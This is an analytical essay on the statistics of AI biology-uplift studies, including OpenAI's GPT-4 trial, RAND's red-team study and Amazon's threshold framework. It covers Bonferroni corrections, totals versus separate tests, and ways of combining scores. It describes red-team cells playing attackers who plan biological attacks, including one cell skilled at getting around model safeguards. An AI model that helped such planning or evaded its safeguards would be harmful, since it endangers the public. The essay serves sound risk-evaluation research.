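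The researchers set this rule in advance, so they weren't picking a metric after seeing the results. But a rule that accepts any of several metrics gives a useless model several chances to look dangerous, so they used a Bonferroni correction to compensate. They also required the metric to rise by at least 10% of its range, and to rise significantly both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise a plan they already had. Requiring a significant rise in both cases makes false positives rarer. They found no material uplift in biology.

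Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, would reserve corrections for cases much like this one, where a confirmatory study combines several tests into one final decision. According to a summary of the debate in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, they thought exploratory analyses often lack the clear structure that a correction requires. Their position is nearly the opposite of Marcus's rule. According to the same summary, other researchers do recommend correcting exploratory work, as Marcus does.

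Marcus cites a "recent review" that says Bonferroni should not be applied "routinely". This is probably Armstrong (2014), in *When to use the Bonferroni correction*, a survey of three optometry journals. Armstrong found that some researchers ignored multiple testing, while others corrected for it without giving any reason. The article advises considering Bonferroni in three situations:

- when the researchers want a single test of whether there is no effect anywhere
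- when avoiding a false positive is imperative
- when they run a large number of tests without planned hypotheses.

Marcus's account of the correction covers only the last of these. A tripwire that should go off if GPT-4 helps with any stage is more like the first, so Armstrong's advice allows a correction in OpenAI's study. But it is odd that OpenAI, which worried more about missed dangers than about false alarms, used one of the strictest corrections available.

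Marcus has a point about unrelated tests, because OpenAI's tests overlapped and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. He also has some support from GraphPad, a statistical software company, which says that no correction is necessary when all the comparisons ask the same basic question and agree on the answer. But in its example, a drug trial, patients on the drug did better by a statistically significant margin in each of 25 subgroups. OpenAI's comparisons mostly pointed in the same direction, which is much weaker evidence.

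### Should researchers correct at all?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, went further than Marcus in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), one of the best-known papers on the subject. He argued that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the default explanation for everything. Scientists don't believe this, he said, and they will miss real effects if they act as if they do. He thought it better to follow up some leads that turn out to be wrong.

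This argument applies quite well to uplift studies. Hardly anyone thinks that giving people a capable language model makes exactly no difference to any of their answers, so it is strange to guard against that possibility above all others. But following up a false lead has worse consequences here than in some other fields, because repeating OpenAI's study would be expensive and would teach another group of people about biological weapons.

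Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that the correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Perneger proposed that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why. OpenAI did part of this. If it had printed the 50 p-values in its text, readers could have applied whichever correction they preferred.

Perneger also compared the Bonferroni method to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Andrew Frane replied that this describes a single overall test, not a set of tests that each have a Bonferroni threshold. A researcher who uses Bonferroni can say which results are significant, and the 5% guarantee holds even if some of the other effects are real. Frane is right about the mathematics. In the bread example, Bonferroni identifies baking as where the model helps,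 rather than only suggesting that it helps somewhere. But his reply doesn't answer Perneger's objection about the number of tests, and the loss of power remains.

### Separate claims and joint claims

Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that the need for a correction depends on the claim the researchers want to make. If they would claim "the model helps with at least one stage" when any stage is significant, they need a correction, because each test gives them another chance to be wrong about that claim. They don't need one if they would claim "the model helps with every stage" only when all the stages are significant. They also don't need one if they make a separate claim about each stage, because each claim then depends on one test.

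The dispute is over separate claims. Someone who makes 50 of them about a useless model will probably get some wrong. Rubin accepts this but denies that it matters to any single claim, which still has a 5% false-alarm rate. In a summary of this work, Rubin says researchers shouldn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". Treating the 50 claims as a family means asking whether GPT-4 improved accuracy on one task, or saved students time on another, or made a third seem easier to experts, and so on, and it seems unlikely that anyone would want to know the answer to that combined question.

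Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, uses the term "inconsistent correction" for a common mismatch in which a researcher lowers the significance threshold to protect a joint claim but then makes only separate claims. The correction reduces statistical power to protect a claim the researcher doesn't make.

OpenAI's accuracy result has a similar problem. The main text describes the average gains as not statistically significant, but OpenAI tested each task separately and seems to have applied those results to the average. The average over five tasks is one number per cohort, so the natural test is a single test of that average or, equivalently, of the total. According to footnote C, that test would have been significant for at least one group.

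Marcus has the stronger argument here. There is no obvious reason to correct a claim about average accuracy for 50 tests, or even for five, though a smaller correction might be justified. If OpenAI wanted to report uplift when either cohort improved, it had two tests and a threshold of 0.025. If completeness also counted, it had four tests and a threshold of 0.0125. A p-value of 0.005 for total accuracy would meet both thresholds, while a p-value of 0.04 would meet neither, and the footnote is consistent with either value. Marcus's conclusion that the result "should be viewed as significant" therefore goes further than the published evidence supports.

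Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers whether it matters if researchers choose a test after seeing the results. The "error statistical" approach counts every test they ran, including any they didn't report. If they ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level and reported the one that was significant, their false-alarm rate was up to 64%. The "formal inference" approach, which Rubin favours, counts only the tests behind the reported claim, so the rate for that claim is still 5%. By this standard, a test of total accuracy is equally good whether researchers chose it before or after seeing the scores.

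The error statistical approach makes more sense for a tripwire, because a company that raises the alarm whenever any of six analyses is significant will have more false alarms than a company that runs only one, however it words its report. But the approach's criticism applies mainly to hidden tests, and OpenAI disclosed its five metrics and included the unfavourable footnote. Readers therefore know roughly how many analyses OpenAI tried, but they don't have the p-value they would need to correct for them.

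Later researchers with several outcomes can avoid most of this trouble by choosing a primary outcome or one global measure instead of adjusting their p-values, as MPOG (2025), a research consortium that studies surgery and anaesthesia, advises. The primary outcome of the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was completion of three core tasks, which did not differ significantly between participants with models (5.2%) and those without (6.6%).

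The trial also tested four tasks separately, which raised the multiple-comparison problem again. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. The researchers called the difference significant (p = 0.025), but a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. Since the main conclusion didn't depend on this result, it is reasonable to treat it as a lead and not worry much about the correction.

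### Walsh's account and what came after

In March 2024, Walsh wrote about the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but applied footnote C to the results in general, although it concerns only total accuracy. Removing the correction would probably have made little difference to the results for innovation, time taken or self-rated difficulty, where OpenAI saw no clear trend. OpenAI also reported no significant difference in how many answers scored at least 7 or 8 for accuracy, even when it totalled them across tasks.

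Walsh also wrote that OpenAI had used "just one threat scenario", and warned that the results might not apply to others. The five tasks concerned five different agents and processes, so a gain in total accuracy would be broader evidence than Walsh's description suggests, though the warning is still partly valid.

Walsh made a stronger point in noting that the same difference in scores could have been significant with more participants. A gap of half a standard deviation is significant at 0.05 with about 23 people in each arm, but at 0.001 it takes about 80. The article also describes a group in RAND's earlier study that had a lot of experience with language models and scored almost twice as much on average as the comparable teams. If people differ that much in skill, the scores vary more, and a small study with a strict threshold is even less likely to detect what the model adds.

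No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published a reply to Marcus, the missing p-value or a reanalysis of the data. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, lists both the study and Marcus's critique in its references. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* wrongly groups the study with evaluations that "relied on qualitative judgments without control groups, randomization, or predefined statistical thresholds". OpenAI's study had control groups, random assignment and a statistical threshold, which is the subject of this dispute.

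To settle what footnote C means, someone would need to add up each participant's five accuracy scores in the raw data and run three t-tests, one for the experts, one for the students and one for all 100 people.

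## Testing each stage separately or one total score

In OpenAI's study, it can be true both that GPT-4 made no significant difference to accuracy on any single task and that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant. Testing only the total avoids the correction for multiple comparisons, and the total is a more precise measurement than any of the scores that go into it.

### Why a total can be significant when no stage is

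Suppose a trial has five stages and 25 people in each arm, and the model arm is ahead by 0.45 standard deviations at every stage. Each stage then has a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, so none is significant even without a correction. But if the scores for any two stages have a correlation of 0.3, the p-value for the total is about 0.01. (A correlation of 0 means that a person's score at one stage tells you nothing about their score at another, and 1 means that it tells you everything.)

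A person's score at one stage depends partly on luck, such as whether their first search turns up a useful page. Over five stages, good and bad luck partly cancel out, but the model's help adds up because it pushes every score in the same direction.

The size of this benefit depends on the correlation. If each of *k* scores has a standard deviation of *s*, and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is *ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*². The first term comes from the separate scores and the second from the pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

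*s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

It doesn't matter whether researchers test the average or the total, since dividing everyone's total by five shrinks the gap and the spread equally.

With five stages and a correlation of 0.3, the average has a variance of 0.44*s*² and a standard deviation of about 0.66*s*. If the model raises the score on every stage by 0.5*s*, the average also rises by 0.5*s*, which is about 0.75 of its own standard deviation. The table shows how this effect and the power change with the correlation, for a one-sided test at 0.05 with 25 people in each arm.

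| Correlation between stages | Effect on the average, in its own standard deviations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 54% |

In the last row, the five stages all measure the same thing, so averaging them adds nothing. Adding stages helps less and less unless the correlation is 0. At a correlation of 0.3, the effect on the average can't exceed 0.91 standard deviations, however many stages there are.

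A test of one stage with a Bonferroni correction for five has 27% power. Dropping the correction raises this to 54%, and then averaging the stages raises it to 84%. Marcus and OpenAI both discussed the correction, but if the tasks had a correlation of about 0.3, averaging mattered just as much.

### What footnote C implies about the scores

If footnote C refers to the experts, their average accuracy scores must have had a standard deviation below about 1.86. The table shows the lower limits that apply if OpenAI should have corrected for other totals too. Its last column gives the equivalent limit for scores on a single task, assuming a correlation of 0.3.

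| Totals in the family | Tests | Limit for average scores | Limit for single-task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' accuracy | 1 | 1.86 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy, both cohorts | 2 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy and completeness, both cohorts | 4 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| All five metrics, both cohorts | 10 | 1.16 | 1.7 |

The first limit is easy to meet. If every score from 1 to 10 were equally common on each task, the standard deviation would be 2.9, so the experts' total could have been significant even with scores spread across almost the whole scale. The last limit is much harder to meet.

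The average gap was 0.88, so at least one task had a gap that large or larger, yet OpenAI found no significant gap on any task. Even at the strictest plausible threshold of 0.001, the scores on that task must also have had a standard deviation of at least 0.95. OpenAI's two statements are therefore compatible for almost any realistic spread of scores, so footnote C is unsurprising.

OpenAI's text gives no standard deviations, so the raw scores are needed to determine how much correction the result could undergo and still be significant. If the standard deviation were 2 on each task, the p-value for the experts' total would be about 0.012, which is just low enough to remain significant after correction for four tests but too high for ten.

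OpenAI found no significant difference in the number of high scores per participant, but described the effect sizes as "moderately large". The effects must have been smaller than 0.47 standard deviations, unless OpenAI used a stricter test than a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The lack of a significant difference doesn't contradict footnote C, because a count of high scores ignores most of the information in the scores. For example, if an answer improves from 3 to 6, the total rises by three points but the count doesn't change.

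### Five coins in a row

On all five tasks, more experts reached the cut-off of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails. The chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 0.03, so he called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent the way coin flips are. If random assignment happened to put the more capable experts in the model arm, that arm would tend to score higher on every task, even if GPT-4 didn't help.

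If the correlation between tasks is 0.5, a useless model has a 1 in 6 chance of coming out ahead on all five. If you draw six independent random numbers from the same normal distribution and subtract one of them from each of the other five, any two of the differences have a correlation of 0.5, because they share the subtracted number. The five differences therefore behave like the gaps on the five tasks. They are all positive only if the subtracted number is the smallest of the six, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

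With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 10, and a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to raise it above 0.05. The true chance is almost certainly higher than 1 in 32, but it may be lower than 1 in 6 because Marcus was counting people above a cut-off, and such counts are usually less correlated than the scores themselves.

The friend who told Marcus to expect a "massively significant" effect made a similar argument, that "9 out of the 10 pairwise comparisons were in the same direction". These were apparently the accuracy results for five tasks in two cohorts. If GPT-4 had no effect and all ten results were independent, at least nine would favor it about 1 time in 93. The two cohorts contained different people, so their results are independent of each other, but the five results within each cohort are not. With a correlation of 0.5 within each cohort, at least nine of the ten would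 favor GPT-4 by chance 1 time in 12, and with a correlation of 0.3 about 1 time in 21. This is mild evidence that GPT-4 helped, and a weak basis for such a confident prediction.

The friend had in mind an analysis of covariance, which compares the arms after adjusting for differences between participants before the trial. The adjustment increases power only if those differences predict the scores. OpenAI looked at how much people already used language models and found no effect on their mean accuracy. Laboratory experience might have predicted the scores better.

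*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is a more extreme example. It divided four laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the model arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Nobody can complete a step without completing the earlier steps in that task, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Treating the steps as 22 independent coin tosses would ignore this and put the chance of a result at least that lopsided in the model's favour at about 1 in 180,000. The researchers analysed how far each person got in each task, and found a probability of between 81% and 96% that the model helped, depending on the task.

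Counting directions also ignores the size of each gap. A test of the total uses the sizes, and it accounts for the correlation because each person has only one total. Marcus's case for testing the total is therefore much stronger than his coin argument.

### What a total can hide

Suppose people with only the internet average 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 on five stages, for a total of 34. One model raises the first four scores to 9 and leaves the last at 2. Another raises the last to 6 and leaves the others alone. Both totals are 38, but only the second model has helped with the stage that was stopping people. If that stage is a bottleneck, the first model may make no practical difference. (The next section considers scores that give more weight to the weakest stage.)

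The total can also miss help that improves only one stage. Averaging over five stages shrinks that gain to a fifth of its size, while chance variation in the other four still adds noise.

A raw total also gives more influence to stages whose scores vary more, even if the researchers didn't intend it. If scores on one stage range from 1 to 10 and scores on another from 4 to 6, the first stage will largely determine who has a high total. Researchers can avoid this by dividing each score by its stage's standard deviation before adding them.

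### Global tests

Medical researchers often face the same problem, because a drug may affect pain, mobility and sleep, and no single measure captures all three. *Istore*, a project on statistical methods for rare-disease trials, separates methods that test each outcome and then combine the results from methods that combine the outcomes first and run one test.

Testing each stage separately doesn't always require a correction. Researchers can require every stage to be significant, but a trial of OpenAI's size would pass that test only about 13% of the time if AI raised scores by half a standard deviation at all five stages and the correlation between stages was 0.3. They can also test outcomes in a fixed order, each at the 0.05 level, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. OpenAI could have tested total accuracy first and gone on to the separate tasks only if the total was significant.

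For the second approach, O'Brien proposed several *global tests*, which combine the outcomes into one result, in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984). In the simplest, researchers rank everyone from both arms on each stage, add up each person's ranks, and compare the sums between arms. In the bread trial, A is the best of the eight bakers at every stage and gets 8 + 8 + 8 = 24. F gets 7 for mixing, 7 for proving and 1 for baking, a total of 15. The average is 11.25 in the internet arm and 15.75 in the model arm, and a t-test gives a ratio of 1.05, compared with 0.86 for the raw totals. The ratio is higher because ranking reduces A's lead, but it is still well below the 1.94 needed for significance.

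Another of O'Brien's tests adds up the t-test ratios from the separate stages and divides the sum by the square root of the sum of all the entries in the correlation table. *Monte Carlo simulation of OLS and linear mixed model inference* gives this formula and used the test on gene activity data. In the trial at the start of this section, each stage has a ratio of 1.59, so the five add up to 7.95. The correlation table has five 1s on its diagonal and twenty 0.3s elsewhere, which add up to 11. Dividing 7.95 by √11 gives 2.40, the same ratio as a t-test on the total. The two tests differ only when some stages have more widely spread scores than others.

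A third version gives less weight to stages that mostly repeat what the others measure. *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy* warns that in small samples this version can produce far too many false positives, and that some of its weights can become negative. A negative weight would count a better answer as evidence against uplift. According to *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, many researchers have found inflated false-positive rates in O'Brien's t-statistics. That paper recommends a simpler test, which can also combine different kinds of outcome, such as an average score and a success rate. A plain total with weights fixed in advance avoids inflated false-positive rates because it needs only an ordinary t-test.

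All these tests are designed to detect a general improvement. *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* explains that O'Brien's tests were designed for effects in the same direction and of similar size, and that they outperform Hotelling's T² test under those conditions. Hotelling's test is designed to detect any difference between the arms, including one where the model helps with two stages and harms three, so it is better at finding an isolated effect.

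The table compares three analyses of a trial with 25 people per arm and a correlation of 0.3. The figures are approximate.

| Analysis | Power if the model adds 0.5 standard deviations at every stage | Power if it adds 1 standard deviation at one stage only |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided test of the total at 0.05 | 84% | 28% |
| Five one-sided tests at 0.01, counting any significant result | 67% | 87% |
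| Hotelling's test at 0.05 | 45% | 83% |

Testing each stage separately is somewhat worse here than testing the total score at detecting general help, but far better at detecting help with a single stage. Five corrected tests are therefore a reasonable choice for a tripwire meant to catch either kind, and the dispute over OpenAI's study may make separate tests look worse than they are. OpenAI's larger problem was probably that it corrected for far more than five tests.

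*Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes a two-step compromise. Researchers first test whether the effect differs between outcomes, then pool the outcomes if they find no significant difference. In a small trial, the first step will often miss real differences, so researchers will pool stages they should have kept separate.

### Models that pool the stages and still estimate each one

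A *hierarchical model* estimates the average effect and the effect at each stage together. It moves each stage's estimate towards the average, and further when that stage's data are noisy or the effects seem similar across stages.

In a simple version, the weight on a stage's own result is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across stages and σ is the standard error of one stage's estimate. Suppose GPT-4's true effects on the five tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.57, as it would if scores had a standard deviation of 2. The weight is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.32), or about 0.22. If one task showed a gap of 2 points and the average was 0.88, the estimated effect for that task would be 0.88 + 0.22 × 1.12, or about 1.13, because most of its difference from the average would be attributed to chance.

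In the laboratory trial, the estimated effect depended on the method of analysis. Only four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks, so the observed success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without. The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks, and the estimated ratio for the same core tasks was 1.32. Its 95% *credible interval* ran from 0.69 to 2.35, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

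The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because nine successes provide little information and the AI arm did better on four of the five separate tasks. For a typical new task of the same kind, the pooled estimate of the ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Pooling made the result more favourable to the AI models, but it was still inconclusive.

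The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on the effects being similar across tasks, which there is reason to doubt because the participants' transcripts suggest that the AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often made errors in molecular cloning. When the researchers tried three other statistical models, the pooled estimates were broadly similar but the estimates for individual tasks changed. The pooled estimate is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate for any one task.

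### Eight benchmarks and one ratio

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* pooled much more varied tasks. Its 57 participants worked on eight benchmarks (sets of test questions or computer tasks) and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants in the model arm could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The study was effectively two experiments. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task in a randomly assigned arm. The ten novices gave about 390 answers to the 206 questions in the six written benchmarks. Those answers provide a lot of information about the questions but much less about how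 novices differ from one another, because they came from only ten people.

The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is probably an odds ratio, since the paper calls its 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) an odds-ratio interval. The paper reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about a 3.5-fold increase. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At 5% accuracy the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, consistent with the reported figure.

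For this result, the paper says only that the researchers adjusted for variability. It gives more detail about how they pooled results in the analysis of what participants wrote about their work. For that analysis, they mostly used *mixed-effects models*, which account for differences in people's ability and in question difficulty. They then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight, so one with 18 questions could count as much as one with 60.

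The weights matter because the results varied so much:

| Benchmark or task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

For the two capabilities tests and Long-Form Virology, the average of the three ratios is 3.4. Averaging the scores before comparing the arms gives a ratio of only 1.7, because Long-Form Virology has by far the highest internet-only score and dominates the average. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the typical proportional gain on a benchmark and the second describes the gain in the average score.

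Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark without a significant difference between the arms. The researchers suggest this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. They also accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' instructions for the last of the benchmark's six parts, so they scored that part on seven criteria instead of ten.

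Its overall score also doesn't show how the results differed between parts. The two arms did equally well on the first part, the model arm did significantly better on the fourth, and the internet-only arm did better on the second, third and fifth. Similarly, models helped significantly with two of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, but nobody in either arm scored any points on the third.

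## Whether a strong stage can make up for a failed one

Adding up the scores in the bread trial let plan F's good mixing and proving make up for its terrible baking. Researchers who object to that can combine the scores differently.

### Four ways to combine the parts

- The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. A point gained on any part makes up for a point lost on any other.
- The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes a root (the square root for two parts, the cube root for three). Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so a fall from 4 to 2 takes a rise from 4 to 8 to offset it. Nothing can offset a score of 0.
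- The *minimum* is the lowest score. Improving any other part makes no difference.
- The *product of success probabilities* multiplies the chances that each part would work. Five parts that each have an 80% chance give the whole plan a 33% chance. The calculation is exact if each probability assumes that the earlier parts have worked.

In educational testing, a rule is *compensatory* if a good result on one part can make up for a bad one on another, and *noncompensatory* if candidates have to pass every part. Onishi (2018) uses these terms in a study of a Japanese certification exam for family doctors. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, the minimum is not compensatory at all, and the other two rules are in between.

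Suppose the baker grades two more plans. Plan P's three stages score 9, 9 and 3, and plan Q's all score 6. The baker thinks a stage that scores 9 works 95% of the time, a 6 works 70% and a 3 works 20%.

| Rule | Plan P | Plan Q | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0 | 6.0 | P |
| Geometric mean | 6.2 | 6.0 | P |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | Q |
| Product of success probabilities | 18% | 34% | Q |

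The geometric mean and the product both multiply, but they rank P and Q differently here because the baker's probabilities are not proportional to the scores. If every point were worth 10 percentage points, P would have a 24% chance and Q a 22% chance, and the two rules would give the same ranking. The product therefore depends on how experts translate scores into probabilities, which few studies ask them to do.

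### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest used the geometric mean in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), the full report of the RAND trial. Its 45 participants worked in 15 teams of three, called cells. Each cell played a malicious group planning a biological attack and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write its plan.

The main comparison involved 12 cells and four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Three extra cells with models worked on the third scenario. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and the other was skilled at getting around models' safeguards.

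Eight experts judged the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws that make the plan unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used a *Delphi* procedure, in which experts score separately, discuss their reasons and then score again. At a two-day meeting, the expert with the lowest score for a plan spoke first, then the one with the highest, then the others. The procedure lowered the plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

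RAND then defined a plan's *viability* as the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores. The table gives the averages for the 12 main cells.

| Score (1–9) | Internet only (4 cells) | With a model (8 cells) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

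Cells with LLM access scored slightly lower overall than those without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the results are compatible with a moderate increase in score or a somewhat larger decrease. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on viability than cells with only the internet (p = 0.87), and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

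LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users said they had gone back to searching the internet. The LLM B cells got more answers but had to spend time checking them. Mouton and colleagues thought who was in a cell probably mattered more than whether it had a model. For example, one of the extra cells wrote the highest-scoring plan, apparently without much help from its model. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and RAND suspected it had underperformed.

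None of the plans was satisfactory, which would have required a score of at least 7.

### How much the geometric mean mattered

The geometric mean made the largest difference in the third scenario, where the LLM A cell wrote a plan with fairly good operations but hopeless biology.

| Cell in the third scenario | Biological | Operational | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
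| Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.57 | 3.00 |
| LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.88 | 2.37 | 1.25 |
| Internet-only lead | | | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.75 |

The internet-only cell leads under all three rules, but its lead under the minimum is more than twice as large as under the arithmetic mean. RAND's choice is easy to defend here because the LLM A cell based its operational plan on false assumptions about the biology, and an arithmetic mean would give it credit for work it could never use.

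In the first scenario, the LLM A cell scored 3.00 for biology and 2.75 for operations. It has the same arithmetic mean as the LLM A cell in the third scenario (2.88), but a higher geometric mean (2.87 versus 2.37). RAND wanted this kind of distinction, and says in a footnote that a plan scoring 3 on both dimensions is more worrying than one scoring 5 and 1.

Over all 12 cells, however, the choice between the two means hardly matters. Recalculating viability from RAND's tables with an arithmetic mean gives the same difference of −0.22, and a p-value of about 0.65 instead of 0.64. The two means are almost equal for most plans because their scores on the two dimensions were similar.

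Taking the lower of each plan's biology and operations scores as its viability changes the result more, because both arms then average 2.94. The internet-only cells were ahead on biology, but three of the four scored lower on operations than on biology, so the minimum excludes most of their lead.

The result also depends on whether researchers take the minimum before or after averaging. The internet-only arm's lower average is 3.06, for operations, while the model arm averages 3.38 on both dimensions, which puts the model arm 0.31 points ahead. Taking the minimum after averaging is misleading here because it lets one cell's good biology make up for another's bad biology, even though the two cells wrote separate plans. The same data have now produced a negative, a zero and a positive effect, though none of these differences is close to significant.

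For one of the extra cells, RAND reports feasibility scores of 3.00 and 1.25, which would give a viability of 1.94, but lists the viability as 1.25. This doesn't affect the comparison of the 12 main cells.

### A problem with multiplying scores

The geometric mean treats a score of 4 as twice as good as a score of 2. Such ratios make sense for probabilities or weights, but RAND's scores stand for descriptions such as "major flaws" and "only minor flaws", which don't imply that one plan is twice as feasible as another.

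The result also depends on the number the scale starts at. If RAND had used the same nine descriptions but numbered them from 0 to 8, the internet-only lead in the third scenario would have been 1.61 points instead of 1.20. The lead under the arithmetic mean would still have been 0.75, because subtracting a point from every score doesn't change the differences between them.

RAND's rule is also more forgiving than it may seem because the scale starts at 1. A plan with unworkable biology and flawless operations would score 1 and 9, for a viability of 3. A plan with two scores of 3, which has significant flaws but might be fixable, would get the same viability. On a scale from 0 to 8, the plan with unworkable biology would get a viability of 0.

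### OpenAI's forfeiture rule

OpenAI used a much stricter rule within each task. An answer that missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that section of the rubric, because in practice the first failure would have made the later steps fail.

Suppose a section has five steps worth two points each. Someone who misses only the first step would get 8 points under ordinary scoring and none under forfeiture, while someone who misses only the last would get 8 under either rule. Walsh points out that a participant who makes one early error and gets everything else right can score about the same as one who knows nothing. But Walsh describes the rule as if an early error cancelled all the remaining steps. OpenAI applied it only within a section, so an error on one task could not reduce anyone's score on the other four.

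Forfeiture makes scores more spread out. If people have a 70% chance of getting each step right without a model and an 80% chance with one, and the steps are independent, the two rules give these results:

| Scoring rule | Average without the model | Average with the model | Typical standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Forfeiture | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

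The model's benefit grows from 1 point to 1.5 points, but the standard deviation doubles, so a trial would need about 70% more people to detect it with the same power. OpenAI's rubric was surely more complicated than this, but forfeiture may have been one reason its study could detect only very large effects.

The rule also makes a model's measured benefit depend on which step it helps with. If the model raises the chance of getting one step right from 70% to 90% and doesn't affect the others, the gain under ordinary scoring is 0.4 points for any step. Under forfeiture, the gain is 1.1 points for the first step but only 0.1 for the last, because few people get that far without an error. A model that helps greatly with the hardest, final steps could therefore show almost no measured benefit.

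That might be the right answer for a beginner who would never reach those steps, but it would be wrong for someone who already knew the basics or could get help with them elsewhere.

### Why OpenAI's total does not describe a plan

OpenAI's scoring was strict within each task, but averaging across tasks let high scores fully offset low ones. Someone with four scores of 10 and one of 1 would average 8.2 for accuracy, even though a real plan with a failed stage might achieve nothing.

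But the five tasks concerned unrelated agents and processes, so they did not form a chain that the minimum or product of their scores could measure. An average is a better summary here, although even a high average would not indicate a complete plan.

The five laboratory tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by contrast, modelled a single workflow, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone completed the whole sequence.

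### Grading each part as if the others had worked

The graders in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon study, followed almost the opposite rule from OpenAI's. They scored each part of a plan as if all the earlier parts had succeeded, even when those parts had scored badly. They considered the plan as a whole only at the end, when they estimated its chance of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties.

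With this method, researchers have a separate score for every part, so they can still apply a forfeiture rule later. If they had only the forfeited scores, they couldn't recover what participants got right. The method also suits the product rule, which uses the chance that each part works given that the earlier ones worked.

Amazon did use a noncompensatory rule for one of its secondary criteria. Technical and operational experts separately estimated the plans' chances of success, and Amazon compared the lower of the two panels' averages with a risk threshold based on past plots. For biological plans made with the model, the technical experts estimated an average 2.6% chance of mass casualties and the operational experts estimated 19.6%. The lower figure was below the 4% threshold, but the arithmetic mean of the two (11.1%) or their geometric mean (7.1%) would have exceeded it.

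Whether the minimum was the right choice depends on what the experts were estimating. If each panel judged only its own side of the plan, and both sides had to work, the chance of success could not be higher than the lower estimate. But the instructions asked both panels to judge the plan "in its entirety", so the two figures estimate the same probability and averaging them would be more natural. It's hard to know how much the technical experts considered police work, or the operational experts considered microbiology.

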